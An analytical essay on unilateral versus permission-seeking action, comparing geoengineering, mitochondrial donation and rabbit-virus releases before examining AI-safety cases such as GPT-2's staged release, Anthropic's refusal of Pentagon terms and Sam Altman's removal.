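Tennessee banned the release of substances intended to affect temperature, weather or sunlight in 2024. Florida and Louisiana passed similar laws in June 2025, and Florida's carries prison terms of up to five years. Legislators introduced related bills in many other states. These are the harshest laws geoengineering researchers in America face. They came after Iseman's launches, but the timing alone doesn't show that his launches caused them.

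Most of the evidence suggests that the backlash had sources other than Make Sunsets. Many Americans already believed that the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals that the government sprays on purpose. In a 2016 survey of 1,000 Americans by Dustin Tingley and Gernot Wagner, six years before Make Sunsets existed, about 10% called this "completely true" and a further 20 to 30% "somewhat true". EPA states that the trails are ordinary condensation from engine exhaust and are unrelated to geoengineering.

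The laws also look more like a response to this belief than to a balloon company. The preamble to Tennessee's bill warned of experiments by the federal government or people acting for it. Florida requires airports to report aircraft carrying weather-modification equipment, which would not help the state find two men launching balloons from a camper van. Florida's ban also covers cloud seeding, an older practice of adding particles to clouds to produce rain or snow. Nine other states were using it in 2024.

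Make Sunsets probably helped these bills a little. Supporters could now answer the objection that nobody was doing such a thing by pointing to a company that was, and EPA knew of no other private actor that had released reflective particles in the United States. Careful research attracted attention too. Some supporters of the Tennessee bill cited a White House report on the subject that Congress had ordered in March 2022, a month before Iseman's first launch. The same states would most likely have passed much the same laws without Iseman.

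### Did the launches lead to better rules?

Some people think the affair helped the field. Frances Beinecke, a veteran environmentalist on the Climate Overshoot Commission, told Reuters that it had shown the need for rules on research as well as eventual use. David Keith, a leading geoengineering scientist, dismissed the launches as theatre but said that "stunts can be effective in changing minds". Iseman said he would welcome clearer regulation but that governments were moving "too slowly".

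The dates only modestly support this view. Within about six weeks of Mexico's announcement, 60 scientists signed a letter in favour of research and the UN Environment Programme recommended further study. But a UN report takes much longer than six weeks to prepare, and work on the 2023 White House report began before the launches became public. It is hard to name a rule that exists because of Make Sunsets.

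The new safeguards also mostly bind people who were already careful. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is giving £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments under controlled conditions. Scientists who take the money accept its safeguards, but Make Sunsets does not need the money and continues to launch balloons.

That funding counts against the gloomier prediction that one reckless company would ruin the field. So does the $60 million that Stardust Solutions, an American and Israeli start-up, announced in October 2025 for work on stratospheric particles. However, the US National Science Foundation invited geoengineering proposals in 2023 and funded none, though its reasons are not public. Researchers have more money than they did before Iseman's launches, but outdoor experiments are still very difficult to carry out. This was already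 true in 2021, when public opposition stopped a Harvard test flight in Sweden.

### Radical flanks

Social scientists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It can hurt moderates by discrediting the whole movement, or help them by making them look reasonable. In the 1980s, the sociologist Herbert Haines found that donations to moderate black organisations in the American civil rights movement had risen as more militant groups became prominent.

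In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two experiments, with 2,772 participants in total, that tested the effect more directly. Participants read about a movement with two groups. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, while the other group used either ordinary tactics or extreme ones such as destroying property. Participants supported the moderates more when the other group used extreme tactics, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Extreme demands without extreme tactics did not have this effect.

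A British survey found something similar outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues questioned 1,415 people before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no comparison group of people who had not heard of the protest, so other news that month could explain some of this small change.

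Other studies have found harm. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza used a survey that was already under way when riots broke out in Barcelona in 2016. Support for the 15-M protest movement was about 12 percentage points lower among people interviewed after the riots than among those interviewed before. In earlier experiments with Chloe Kovacheff, Feinberg and Willer had found that extreme protests reduce support for the movement that carries them out.

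The studies measured support for different groups, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Extreme tactics usually reduce support for the people who use them, and for the whole movement if the public sees it as a single group. Moderates gain support when the public can tell them apart from the extremists. The violence of the tactics and people's prior sympathies also matter. So does presentation, because a reader comparing two short descriptions can see a distinction between groups that would be lost in a newspaper headline.

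Geoengineering researchers are badly placed to benefit from comparison with Make Sunsets. Few people had heard of their work before the company appeared, and if journalists call both activities experiments, many readers will not realise that there are two groups. Survey respondents can like one group and dislike the other, but a regulator's ban on releasing sulphur applies to both. Nobody seems to have tested the effect on public opinion by showing some people a report on the balloons and then asking everyone, including those who had not seen it, whether they support university research. The best protection for researchers may be the visible hostility between the two groups. Make Sunsets co-founder Andrew Song has complained that scientists treat him and Iseman "as pariahs".

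## Did projects that asked permission do better?

Most of the scientists who avoid associating with Make Sunsets seek approval for their own experiments. It is hard to tell from one project's history whether approval would have served its organisers better. The closest available test is to compare it with a similar project whose organisers did ask. Three comparisons are possible: two teams that replaced faulty mitochondria, several attempts to test ways of cooling the climate, and two releases of the same rabbit virus.

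### Mitochondrial donation in Britain and Mexico

Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry 37 genes of their own. Children inherit these genes only from their mothers, and harmful mutations in them can cause blindness, heart failure or death in childhood. In mitochondrial donation, a doctor replaces the chromosomes in a donor's healthy egg with the mother's, either before fertilisation or just after it. A daughter born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so the technique raises some of the same objections as He Jiankui's editing.

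Researchers at Newcastle University applied for a licence to study the technique in May 2004 and waited sixteen months for it. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to propose rules allowing treatment, and in November 2010 the government received a request to use that power. Three scientific reviews, an ethics inquiry and two public consultations followed. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the rules by 382 votes to 128 and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. Craven, Herbert and colleagues (2015), in *Research into Policy*, count 17 years of debate. They belong to the Newcastle team and were answering critics who called the law rushed, but the dates support their view that it was not.

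According to *Scientific and Ethical Issues in Mitochondrial Donation*, the consultation included workshops that participants attended twice, first to learn the background and then to debate the ethics. Some had strong objections, but the regulator concluded that there was general support.

By July 2025, eight children had been born through the Newcastle programme. *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 22 women had begun or completed the procedure and that all the children were healthy at birth. One later developed high blood fats and an irregular heartbeat, which responded to treatment, and another had a form of epilepsy that went away by itself. All were developing normally. Some risk remains, because a few faulty mitochondria can travel with the mother's chromosomes and multiply. One expert quoted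 by the Science Media Centre expects a child eventually to be born with enough faulty mitochondria to cause disease.

John Zhang, the New York fertility doctor who later discussed a joint clinic with He Jiankui, was years ahead of Newcastle. His patients were a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a mitochondrial disease. Zhang's team rebuilt five eggs. Only one became an embryo with the normal number of chromosomes, and a boy was born from it on 6 April 2016. According to Zhang's own article, his team made the embryo in the United States and exported it to Mexico for implantation, although early reports placed the whole procedure in Mexico.

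Sixteen days after the birth, Zhang asked the US Food and Drug Administration for a meeting about a clinical trial. In a letter to Zhang, the FDA (2017) explained that it had declined because the rider Congress passed in December 2015 also covered this technique. The agency also told him that neither the procedure nor the export had been lawful. Zhang had promised not to use the technique in the United States again without approval, but his companies kept advertising it, including as a remedy for age-related infertility.

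The American ban is a poor example of backlash, because Congress passed it four months before the boy was born and nine months before the news came out. Zhang could also have asked for permission first. The boy was born in April 2016, so he was conceived in about July 2015, when the FDA could still have considered an application and had already commissioned a study of the ethics. That study found the technique acceptable in principle, at first only for male embryos, who cannot pass mitochondria on, but it appeared in 2016, after Congress had passed the ban. If Zhang had applied and waited, his patients would probably not have been treated, since Congress has kept renewing the ban.

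Mexico is a better place to look for harm. Zhang said that there were "no rules" there, but Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017), in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*, argue that he probably broke a rule that permits research on assisted fertilisation only to treat sterility that nothing else can solve. His patient could conceive. Conservative politicians were already promoting a bill to ban experiments on embryos, and they now argued for passing it quickly, even with its flaws, to prevent more cases like his. *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques, Scientific Tourism, and the Global Politics of Science* (2017), by the same two scholars and Sarah Chan, points out that such a law would hurt Mexican scientists most, because few of them could afford to take their work abroad as Zhang had. Both articles are good evidence that opponents used the case, but the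 bill was still only a proposal in 2017.

Zhang achieved his direct aim much sooner than the British team. Britain's regulator, the HFEA, had not approved any patients by September 2017, and it first disclosed births in 2023. Since then the programme has produced roughly one child a year, so the delay harmed families, though only a few. But Zhang's work produced only one child, whose parents declined further mitochondrial testing unless it was medically necessary. The British team follows up the children born through its programme, and the HFEA had approved 35 patients by July 2025 (HFEA, 2025). The team has permission to continue, which Zhang never obtained in his own country.

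The British law also gave other countries a model to copy. In March 2022, Australia became the second country to legalise the technique. Mary Herbert, one of the Newcastle scientists, moved to Melbourne partly to help introduce it. But Monash University does not expect the first patients to join its trial until the second half of 2027, more than five years after Australia's law passed.

Clinics elsewhere have adopted the technique with less care. BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation* reports that clinics in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine sell it as an infertility treatment for more than £5,000 per embryo transfer. In *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, Macintosh (2026) thinks that it works and that American law is denying infertile women a useful treatment. The evidence that it works is thin, since the pilot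 study BioNews describes led to six births but had no comparison group. Zhang was advertising the same use by 2017, though nothing shows that the later clinics got the idea from him.

The British case and Zhang's are a fairly close match. The disease was the same, the techniques were nearly the same, and Parliament voted before anyone knew of Zhang's work, so neither outcome influenced the other. The main difference is that the British team had a regulator to ask for permission. But that regulator existed largely because of Edwards and Steptoe, who had gone ahead with IVF without their peers' approval.

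### Two university experiments and a balloon company

Harvard researchers spent ten years preparing the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) but never released any material. They proposed in 2014 to scatter a few kilograms of calcium carbonate powder from a balloon and measure how it changed the surrounding air. An ordinary flight emits more than that amount. In 2019 Harvard appointed an outside advisory committee. The committee's framework covered finances, scientific merit, legality and public engagement, according to Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*.

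In 2021 the team planned to test the balloon over northern Sweden without releasing anything. Leaders of the Sami, the region's indigenous people, objected strongly and complained that the team had made its arrangements without consulting them. The advisory committee recommended against going ahead, and the team called off the flight. In late 2023 the researchers told the committee they intended to suspend the project, and Harvard announced its end in March 2024.

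SCoPEx therefore had elaborate oversight but had barely consulted the people nearest the flight. Talati, who sat on the committee, thinks that oversight came too late and that the team never settled when and how to approach local communities (*The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, 2025). As a member, Talati had some reason to blame the timing rather than the idea of a committee. Earlier consultation might have led to a different site, or only to an earlier refusal, since the Sami leaders opposed the research itself as well as the way the team had treated them.

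In spring 2024, just after Harvard gave up, a team from the University of Washington started spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. The team wanted to test whether its sprayers made particles the right size for brightening clouds. The organisers had checked that the test was legal but had not told the city, which owns the pier. Officials found out from news reports, according to CBS News' *Alameda nixes climate geoengineering experiment to test technology*.

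In early May, the city asked the team to pause because the spraying broke the museum's lease. In June, the council voted unanimously to end the experiment, even though the city's experts had found little or no risk, according to the Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*. The City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* lists the council's concerns, including the lack of notice, the researchers' failure to approach regional air and water regulators, and how close the spraying was to young people.

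By the definition used here, the Alameda test was closer to a unilateral act than to a project that asked permission, because the team began its public engagement only after the spraying had started and reporters had written about it. People often group it with SCoPEx because both had universities behind them. That backing did not protect the test, and neither did a finding of little risk once the council felt that the team had withheld information from it.

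Make Sunsets consulted nobody and is still launching balloons, but this does not show that the public finds its launches more acceptable. The university teams had reputations to protect and depended on people who could refuse them, such as a landlord, a launch site operator or a committee. Iseman needed only a balloon and an open field. But he has learned far less from his launches than Harvard hoped to learn from one flight, because his company set out to sell cooling, while SCoPEx was meant to measure particles.

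Because the aims differ so much, this is the weakest of the three comparisons. It mainly shows that openness can be a serious disadvantage in the short run. Talati reports that some scientists now wonder, understandably, whether to be less transparent. Prominent scientists have criticised Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency for supporting outdoor experiments, even though an independent committee that includes Talati oversees them. The agency has also had to answer formal requests for information. Stardust Solutions, the private start-up, has published little about its outdoor work and attracted little attention until recently.

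Talati expects hidden research to provoke a stronger backlash when it comes to light. The Alameda experiment fits that prediction, since the city intervened within weeks of finding out. If the British experiments go ahead and local opposition doesn't stop them, they will be much stronger evidence for asking permission than SCoPEx was against it.

### The same rabbit virus in two countries

Australia and New Zealand began studying rabbit calicivirus together in 1991, and the farmers who later broke the law waited on this official programme for several years. In a secure laboratory, scientists gave the virus to 33 species other than rabbits, from horses to the North Island brown kiwi, and found no infection in any of them. The virus killed 98% of the adult rabbits they tested. *Rabbit calicivirus* (O'Brien and Thomas, 1998) describes what followed. O'Brien and Thomas worked for the government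 bureau that assessed the virus, so they had a stake in the programme they were reviewing.

Field trials started in March 1995 on Wardang Island, off South Australia, where double fences enclosed the rabbits. Within about six months the virus had crossed five kilometres of water to the mainland, most likely carried by insects. It then advanced by as much as 100 kilometres a day, partly because farmers helped spread it, according to New Zealand Geographic. Australia's release was therefore not purely a case of permission either, since accident, and probably some smuggling, had spread the virus across a large area before ministers made a decision.

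The approval process was nevertheless thorough. The government invited public comment and received 472 submissions, of which 78% supported release and 9% opposed it. It also commissioned a health study, which found no difference in illness between people who had been exposed to the virus and people who had not. In September 1996, eleven months after the escape, the agriculture ministers of Australia and New Zealand unanimously approved the virus for use in Australia, but less than a year later New Zealand's own ministry refused to approve it for New Zealand.

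The virus was already spreading when ministers decided whether officials should help spread it, which made approval easier. The escape also meant that ministers could no longer keep the country free of the disease by refusing. But the submissions suggest that most Australians who cared about the question would have agreed anyway. A similar consultation in New Zealand found opinion much more evenly divided, so the smugglers there acted against the wishes of more people.

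Permission made less difference to rabbit numbers than one might expect. In Australia, the virus worked best in the dry country it reached by escaping, where about 90% of rabbits died at some sites. Officials then released it at 785 places. Fewer than half had enough dead rabbits for an observant visitor to notice, about a quarter had no obvious disease, and the results at the rest were unknown. The virus did poorly in wetter regions however it arrived. In New Zealand, too, climate and the age of the rabbits probably mattered more than whether the person spreading the virus had a licence.

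Australia's official programme produced better information about the virus's effects. It monitored more than 60 sites and recorded that native shrubs were growing back and feral cats were declining. New Zealand's farmers had no monitoring plan and were hiding what they had done.

The people behind the New Zealand release also owed a great deal to the official research. Donald and Sally Young had followed it closely and helped to pay for it, and they handled the virus without protective gear because they were convinced it was safe. Their confidence was justified largely because licensed scientists had checked the virus's safety. A unilateral actor who finishes an official project early benefits from the caution of the people being bypassed, so the release's good safety record is weak evidence of what happens when nobody has done the tests.

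The two cases are very close in biology but much less close in politics. The virus and the pest were the same, and the two countries had shared the research. But because the virus escaped in Australia, nobody has observed what a fully authorised first release would have achieved. The comparison is therefore between an accidental escape and an illegal release, each followed by legal approval to use the virus. In both countries the virus became permanent and the government let farmers use it.

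### Why a list of famous cases misleads

Most attempts at biological control fail, and people outside the field rarely hear about them. O'Brien and Thomas cite an international survey of agents released against weeds, in which 76% failed completely, 18% had limited success and 6% were spectacularly successful. The famous examples therefore give a misleading idea of the success rate. The same problem affects any list of unilateral acts, including the cases discussed here, because people write about such acts when something notable happens.

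Suppose people carry out 100 unilateral acts and 20 succeed. If others remember 90% of the successes and 25% of the failures, the record contains 18 successes and 20 failures. A historian would calculate a success rate of 47%, more than twice the true rate of 20%. If others instead remember 50% of the successes and 90% of the failures, the record contains 10 successes and 72 failures, and the apparent rate is 12%.

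In general, let s be the true success rate, a the chance that people remember a success, and b the chance that they remember a failure. The success rate in the record is

r = as / (as + b(1 − s)).

The odds of success in the record are the true odds multiplied by a/b, so the distortion depends only on how much more memorable one result is than the other. In the example, the true odds are 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 0.9/0.25, or 3.6, makes them nearly even.

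The same calculation can also give the true success rate from the recorded one. If half the recorded acts succeeded, the true rate is 20% if successes are four times as memorable as failures, and 80% if failures are four times as memorable as successes. Without some idea of a/b, we can learn very little about how often acting alone works by counting famous cases.

The historical record could overrepresent either successes or failures. People remember successes when the act leaves behind users, companies or grateful patients who keep telling the story. IVF has millions of families and a Nobel Prize, while hardly anyone remembers Landrum Shettles, whose colleagues stopped his attempt in 1973. Failures are more memorable when they cause a scandal, as He Jiankui's did. A small success may leave no trace, especially if it depended on nobody noticing. If Armand-Delille's virus had reduced the rabbits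 on his estate without spreading beyond its walls, virologists would not have written about him.

Counting only acts in which someone else claimed a say also biases the sample toward failures. People are more likely to claim a say when things go badly, and they tend to forget the original objections when everyone is pleased with the result.

Failures are harder to find among projects that ask permission than among unilateral ones. A refused application usually leaves little public record, and a researcher who expects refusal may never apply. Britain's mitochondrial programme is well documented because it was approved, and SCoPEx is unusual in having failed publicly. The few permission-seeking projects described here therefore probably make asking permission look more productive than it is.

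Hindsight distorts judgement even of cases that everyone remembers. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces, and told some of them how it had supposedly ended. Whichever ending they were given, they rated it as more likely than people who had not been told an ending did, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it.

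Anyone judging these acts also knows how they turned out. Zimmermann's fear of a ban on encryption looks exaggerated now that private encryption has stayed legal, but he could not have known in 1991 that it would. The British vote on mitochondrial donation passed by a majority of 254 and can look inevitable now, but it did not to the people who spent years preparing for it. A fair test would be whether the actor made a good bet with the information available, but the question here is whether the bet succeeded, and even a reckless one can succeed through luck.

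Actors also restate their goals afterwards, usually in a way that fits the result. Zimmermann had a good reason to wait thirty years before saying that he had wanted PGP to spread abroad, but a late statement that matches the outcome is weaker evidence than one made beforehand. Zhang first presented his work as a way to spare families a fatal disease, but he was soon selling it as a remedy for ageing eggs. If he had built a large fertility business, admirers might now say that this had been his goal from the start.

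The best protection against hindsight is to rely on what people said or did before they knew the result, and to use later accounts only as supporting evidence. We can't do this for the New Zealand smugglers, who left no record from before they knew the result.

### The cases scored

The table follows that rule where the evidence allows. The last column rates how confidently the results can be attributed to the act rather than to other causes. For the reasons just given, counting the successes in a column would not give a success rate.

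| Case | Direct aim | Legal aim | Wider cause | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Acted without agreement** | | | | |
| Myxoma virus, France, 1952 | Met within six weeks | None known | None known | Strong |
| IVF, Britain, 1969–78 | Met | Met by 1990 | Met: millions of births | Fairly strong, though others would have followed |
| Pretty Good Privacy, 1991 | Met | Met, mainly through industry and the courts | Partly met | Strong on its spread, weak on lives protected |
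| Rabbit virus, New Zealand, 1997 | Met, then faded | Mostly met in 1998 | Partly met: savings for some farms | Moderate: another smuggler was likely |
| Iron in the Pacific, 2012 | Bloom likely, more salmon unproven | None declared; rules tightened | No proven gain in income or carbon storage | Weak on salmon and carbon |
| Printable guns, 2013 | Met | Mostly not met; one new criminal law | Unclear | Moderate |
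| Homemade insulin systems, from 2014 | Met | Met in part in 2023 | Better treatment for thousands | Fairly strong |
| Mitochondrial donation, Zhang, 2016 | Met: one birth | Not met in the United States | No clear gain for other families | Moderate |
| Edited embryos, China, 2018 | Partly met, in one twin | Set back, above all in China | Probably set back somewhat | Moderate: poor technology explains most of the delay |
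| Sulphur balloons, from 2022 | Unconfirmed for the first launches | Not met; Mexico announced a ban | No measurable cooling | Strong on cooling, weak on law |
| Sea-salt spraying, Alameda, 2024 | Partly met before the city stopped it | Not met | Little gained | Strong on why it stopped |
| **Asked first** | | | | |
| Mitochondrial donation, Britain | Met: eight births by 2025 | Met in 2015 | Partly met; Australia followed | Strong |
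| Rabbit virus, Australia | Met in dry areas, patchy elsewhere | Met in 1996 | Early signs of recovering vegetation | Moderate: the virus escaped before approval |
| SCoPEx, Harvard | Not met | Not met | Lessons about oversight, no data from the stratosphere | Strong that opposition stopped the Swedish test |

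## Unilateral acts for AI safety so far

None of the acts scored above concerned AI. Companies and individuals have also acted alone on AI in the name of safety, mostly by refusing to supply something, holding back a release or removing somebody from a job. In one of the earlier cases, a single smuggler was enough to bring a rabbit virus to New Zealand, but a company that refuses to supply a technology keeps it from a customer only if every other supplier refuses too.

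The formula behind the unilateralist's curse therefore works against people who hold back. If each of n suppliers independently refuses with probability q, the chance that the customer gets nothing is qⁿ. With four suppliers who are each 80% likely to refuse, that chance is only 41%. Real suppliers watch one another, so much depends on how rivals respond to the first refusal. It might shame them into following or leave them a bigger market.

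| Act | Kind of act | Who else claimed a say | Could others undo or bypass it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Delayed release | Researchers who wanted to study it | Yes, by training a copy |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | Release of a deliberately weakened model | Hardly anyone | Perhaps, by training it further |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Refusal to supply | The Pentagon | Yes, by buying from rivals |
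| Sam Altman's removal, 2023 | Dismissal of a chief executive | Staff and investors | Yes, within five days |
| OpenAI researchers, 2026 | Disputed sharing of information | OpenAI | No, if secrets got out |

### Holding back a model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write passable English paragraphs. The company released a small version at once but withheld the full model because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Some researchers objected that in the meantime outsiders could neither check OpenAI's claims nor study defences.

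That August, about six months after OpenAI restricted GPT-2, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size. Training it took roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to copy GPT-2 but decided not to publish after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. Persuasion did not stop Gokaslan and Cohen, and their release was enough to defeat the restriction.

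OpenAI achieved its direct aim for those six months, though the danger turned out to be small. When it released the full model, it reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the earlier versions. It also cited a survey in which people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, and that of a version half the size 6.72. OpenAI had no legal aim. It hoped more broadly that AI developers would get used to considering misuse before publishing. Many later kept their best models private, but this also protects their revenue, so it is weak evidence that they were following OpenAI's example.

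Before launching Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to try to make the model less capable of them. This restraint was narrower than OpenAI's delay of a whole model.

Moonshot needed nobody's permission to leave out training data, and nobody is known to have objected, so this was hardly a unilateral act. In November it published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This was more like what Zimmermann did, because nobody can now recall the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can train the model further, perhaps on the data Moonshot left out.

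Some evidence suggests that the effects of removing data can survive further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models without text on dangerous biology. The models still lacked this knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, although they could use the information if it was supplied in a prompt. Those models were far smaller than Kimi, and hacking is harder to separate from ordinary programming than biological weapons are from ordinary biology.

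It is too early to say whether rivals will copy Moonshot, since the weights have been public for only a month. OpenAI had already filtered some material on biological and other weapons out of the training data for the open models it released in 2025, so Moonshot was extending an existing practice. Rivals' decisions will depend largely on whether Moonshot falls behind because of its restraint.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

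Anthropic's restraint was much more expensive. In July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the US military, as did Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the intended uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting". Anthropic's model, Claude, was already running on classified networks. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its AI suppliers permit "any lawful use".

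Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive objected to mass surveillance on principle. He pointed out that the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly practical. He thought they might one day be vital to national defence but that current AI was too unreliable, and he had offered to help improve it.

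Neither use had ever been part of the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic. The Pentagon still claimed a say in the matter, arguing that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Anthropic refused openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, whereas the New Zealand farmers hid what they had done and made sure that nobody could reverse it.

In response, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out (WBHM, *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could not do business with it. The Pentagon gave formal notice the following week, a move Fortune (2026) called unprecedented. The government normally reserves this label for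 suppliers from hostile countries.

Anthropic sued on 9 March. The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so the challenges went to two courts, which disagreed. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government. She found that it had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

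On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose other companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The September ruling still stood on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

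### Did military practice change?

The military changed suppliers, but slowly. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Trump's order, and American forces used Claude in the war. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to begin replacing Claude (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). On 5 October an official said the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

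Accounts of the intervening months differ. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, told reporters in September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other companies, and that everything on Maven, the military's main platform for analysing intelligence, had moved "months ago". But Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), relaying a BBC investigation, reports that Claude was still part of Maven well after Hegseth's deadline at the end of August. Former officials and contractors told the BBC that the military had used Claude until late September, including for operations against Iran. Most of these sources were anonymous, and Michael had an interest in making the change look easy.

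The Pentagon turned to Anthropic's rivals. Michael said that troops using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok also joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal at the end of August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

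It is much harder to tell whether Anthropic's refusal prevented either use it objected to. The Pentagon had said that it did not intend to carry out mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions, although Fortune (2026) noted that the two sides might define those terms differently. Amodei had said that, as far as he knew, the exceptions had never hindered the military. If both statements were accurate, the dispute was about future uses, and there was little current practice for the refusal to change.

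OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced within days of the ban, is the best evidence on whether other companies adopted Anthropic's limits. OpenAI (2026) also ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. But the contract quoted in *Our agreement with the Department of War* lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", very close to the wording Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI relied instead on technical controls. It would run its models only on cloud servers, keep them off devices that might guide a weapon, and operate its own software to detect forbidden uses.

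If those controls work, the Pentagon has accepted from OpenAI much of what it punished Anthropic for requesting; otherwise, it has simply replaced a supplier that had firm limits. Nobody outside the arrangement can check whether they work, because the deployments are classified.

Anthropic achieved its direct aim in the sense that the military can't use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons if it doesn't use Claude at all. But the company failed to keep serving the military with those two limits in place, which Amodei had said was its "strong preference". Whether it achieves its legal aim depends on the appeal. A final victory would give other companies some protection when they refuse a government's demands, while a defeat would discourage them from refusing. Nine months of evidence is too little to judge whether Anthropic advanced its wider cause of keeping AI from undermining democracy.

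### The removal of Sam Altman

Unlike Anthropic's leaders, OpenAI's directors could not count on their own company to carry out their decision. In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business, and the board's legal duty was to the organisation's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. On 17 November four of the six directors, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

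The board had the legal right to do this. It resembled the technological cases only because the four directors acted without consulting others who expected a say. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. The other two directors, Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, had no chance to argue against the decision.

Brockman resigned at once, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Sutskever signed their letter and said he regretted his part. The employees admired Altman, and many stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Pollman and Barry describe companies that mobilise keen, well-off users against regulators, and Altman's staff played a similar role against the board. Altman was back within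 five days. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the new board, alongside Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

Accounts differ on how much safety concerns contributed to Altman's dismissal. Emmett Shear, who was chief executive for about two days before Altman returned, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, and OpenAI's March 2024 summary of its findings attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety or the pace of development. On the TED AI Show that May, Toner said Altman had several times misinformed the board about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board could not tell whether they worked. In her account, safety was a reason to care about his honesty, which fits the board's original statement. OpenAI's new leaders rejected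 her account.

WilmerHale also found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company, and that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without warning the people most affected. Sutskever testified in 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, that the process had been rushed and the board inexperienced. The directors knew Altman well but misjudged how everyone else would respond, the kind of error that people who act alone seem especially likely to make. The unilateralist's curse explains less, because a majority of the board had to agree.

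The directors achieved their direct aim for five days. They had no legal aim in the usual sense, but they wanted a board that could overrule the chief executive, and they lost that. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

The effect of the failed dismissal on safety work is less certain. Sutskever and Jan Leike had led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Both left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured at the time of the promise. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever's departure was very probably a result of the failed dismissal. But Leike described a long-running disagreement over priorities, which could have led him to leave even without the dismissal.

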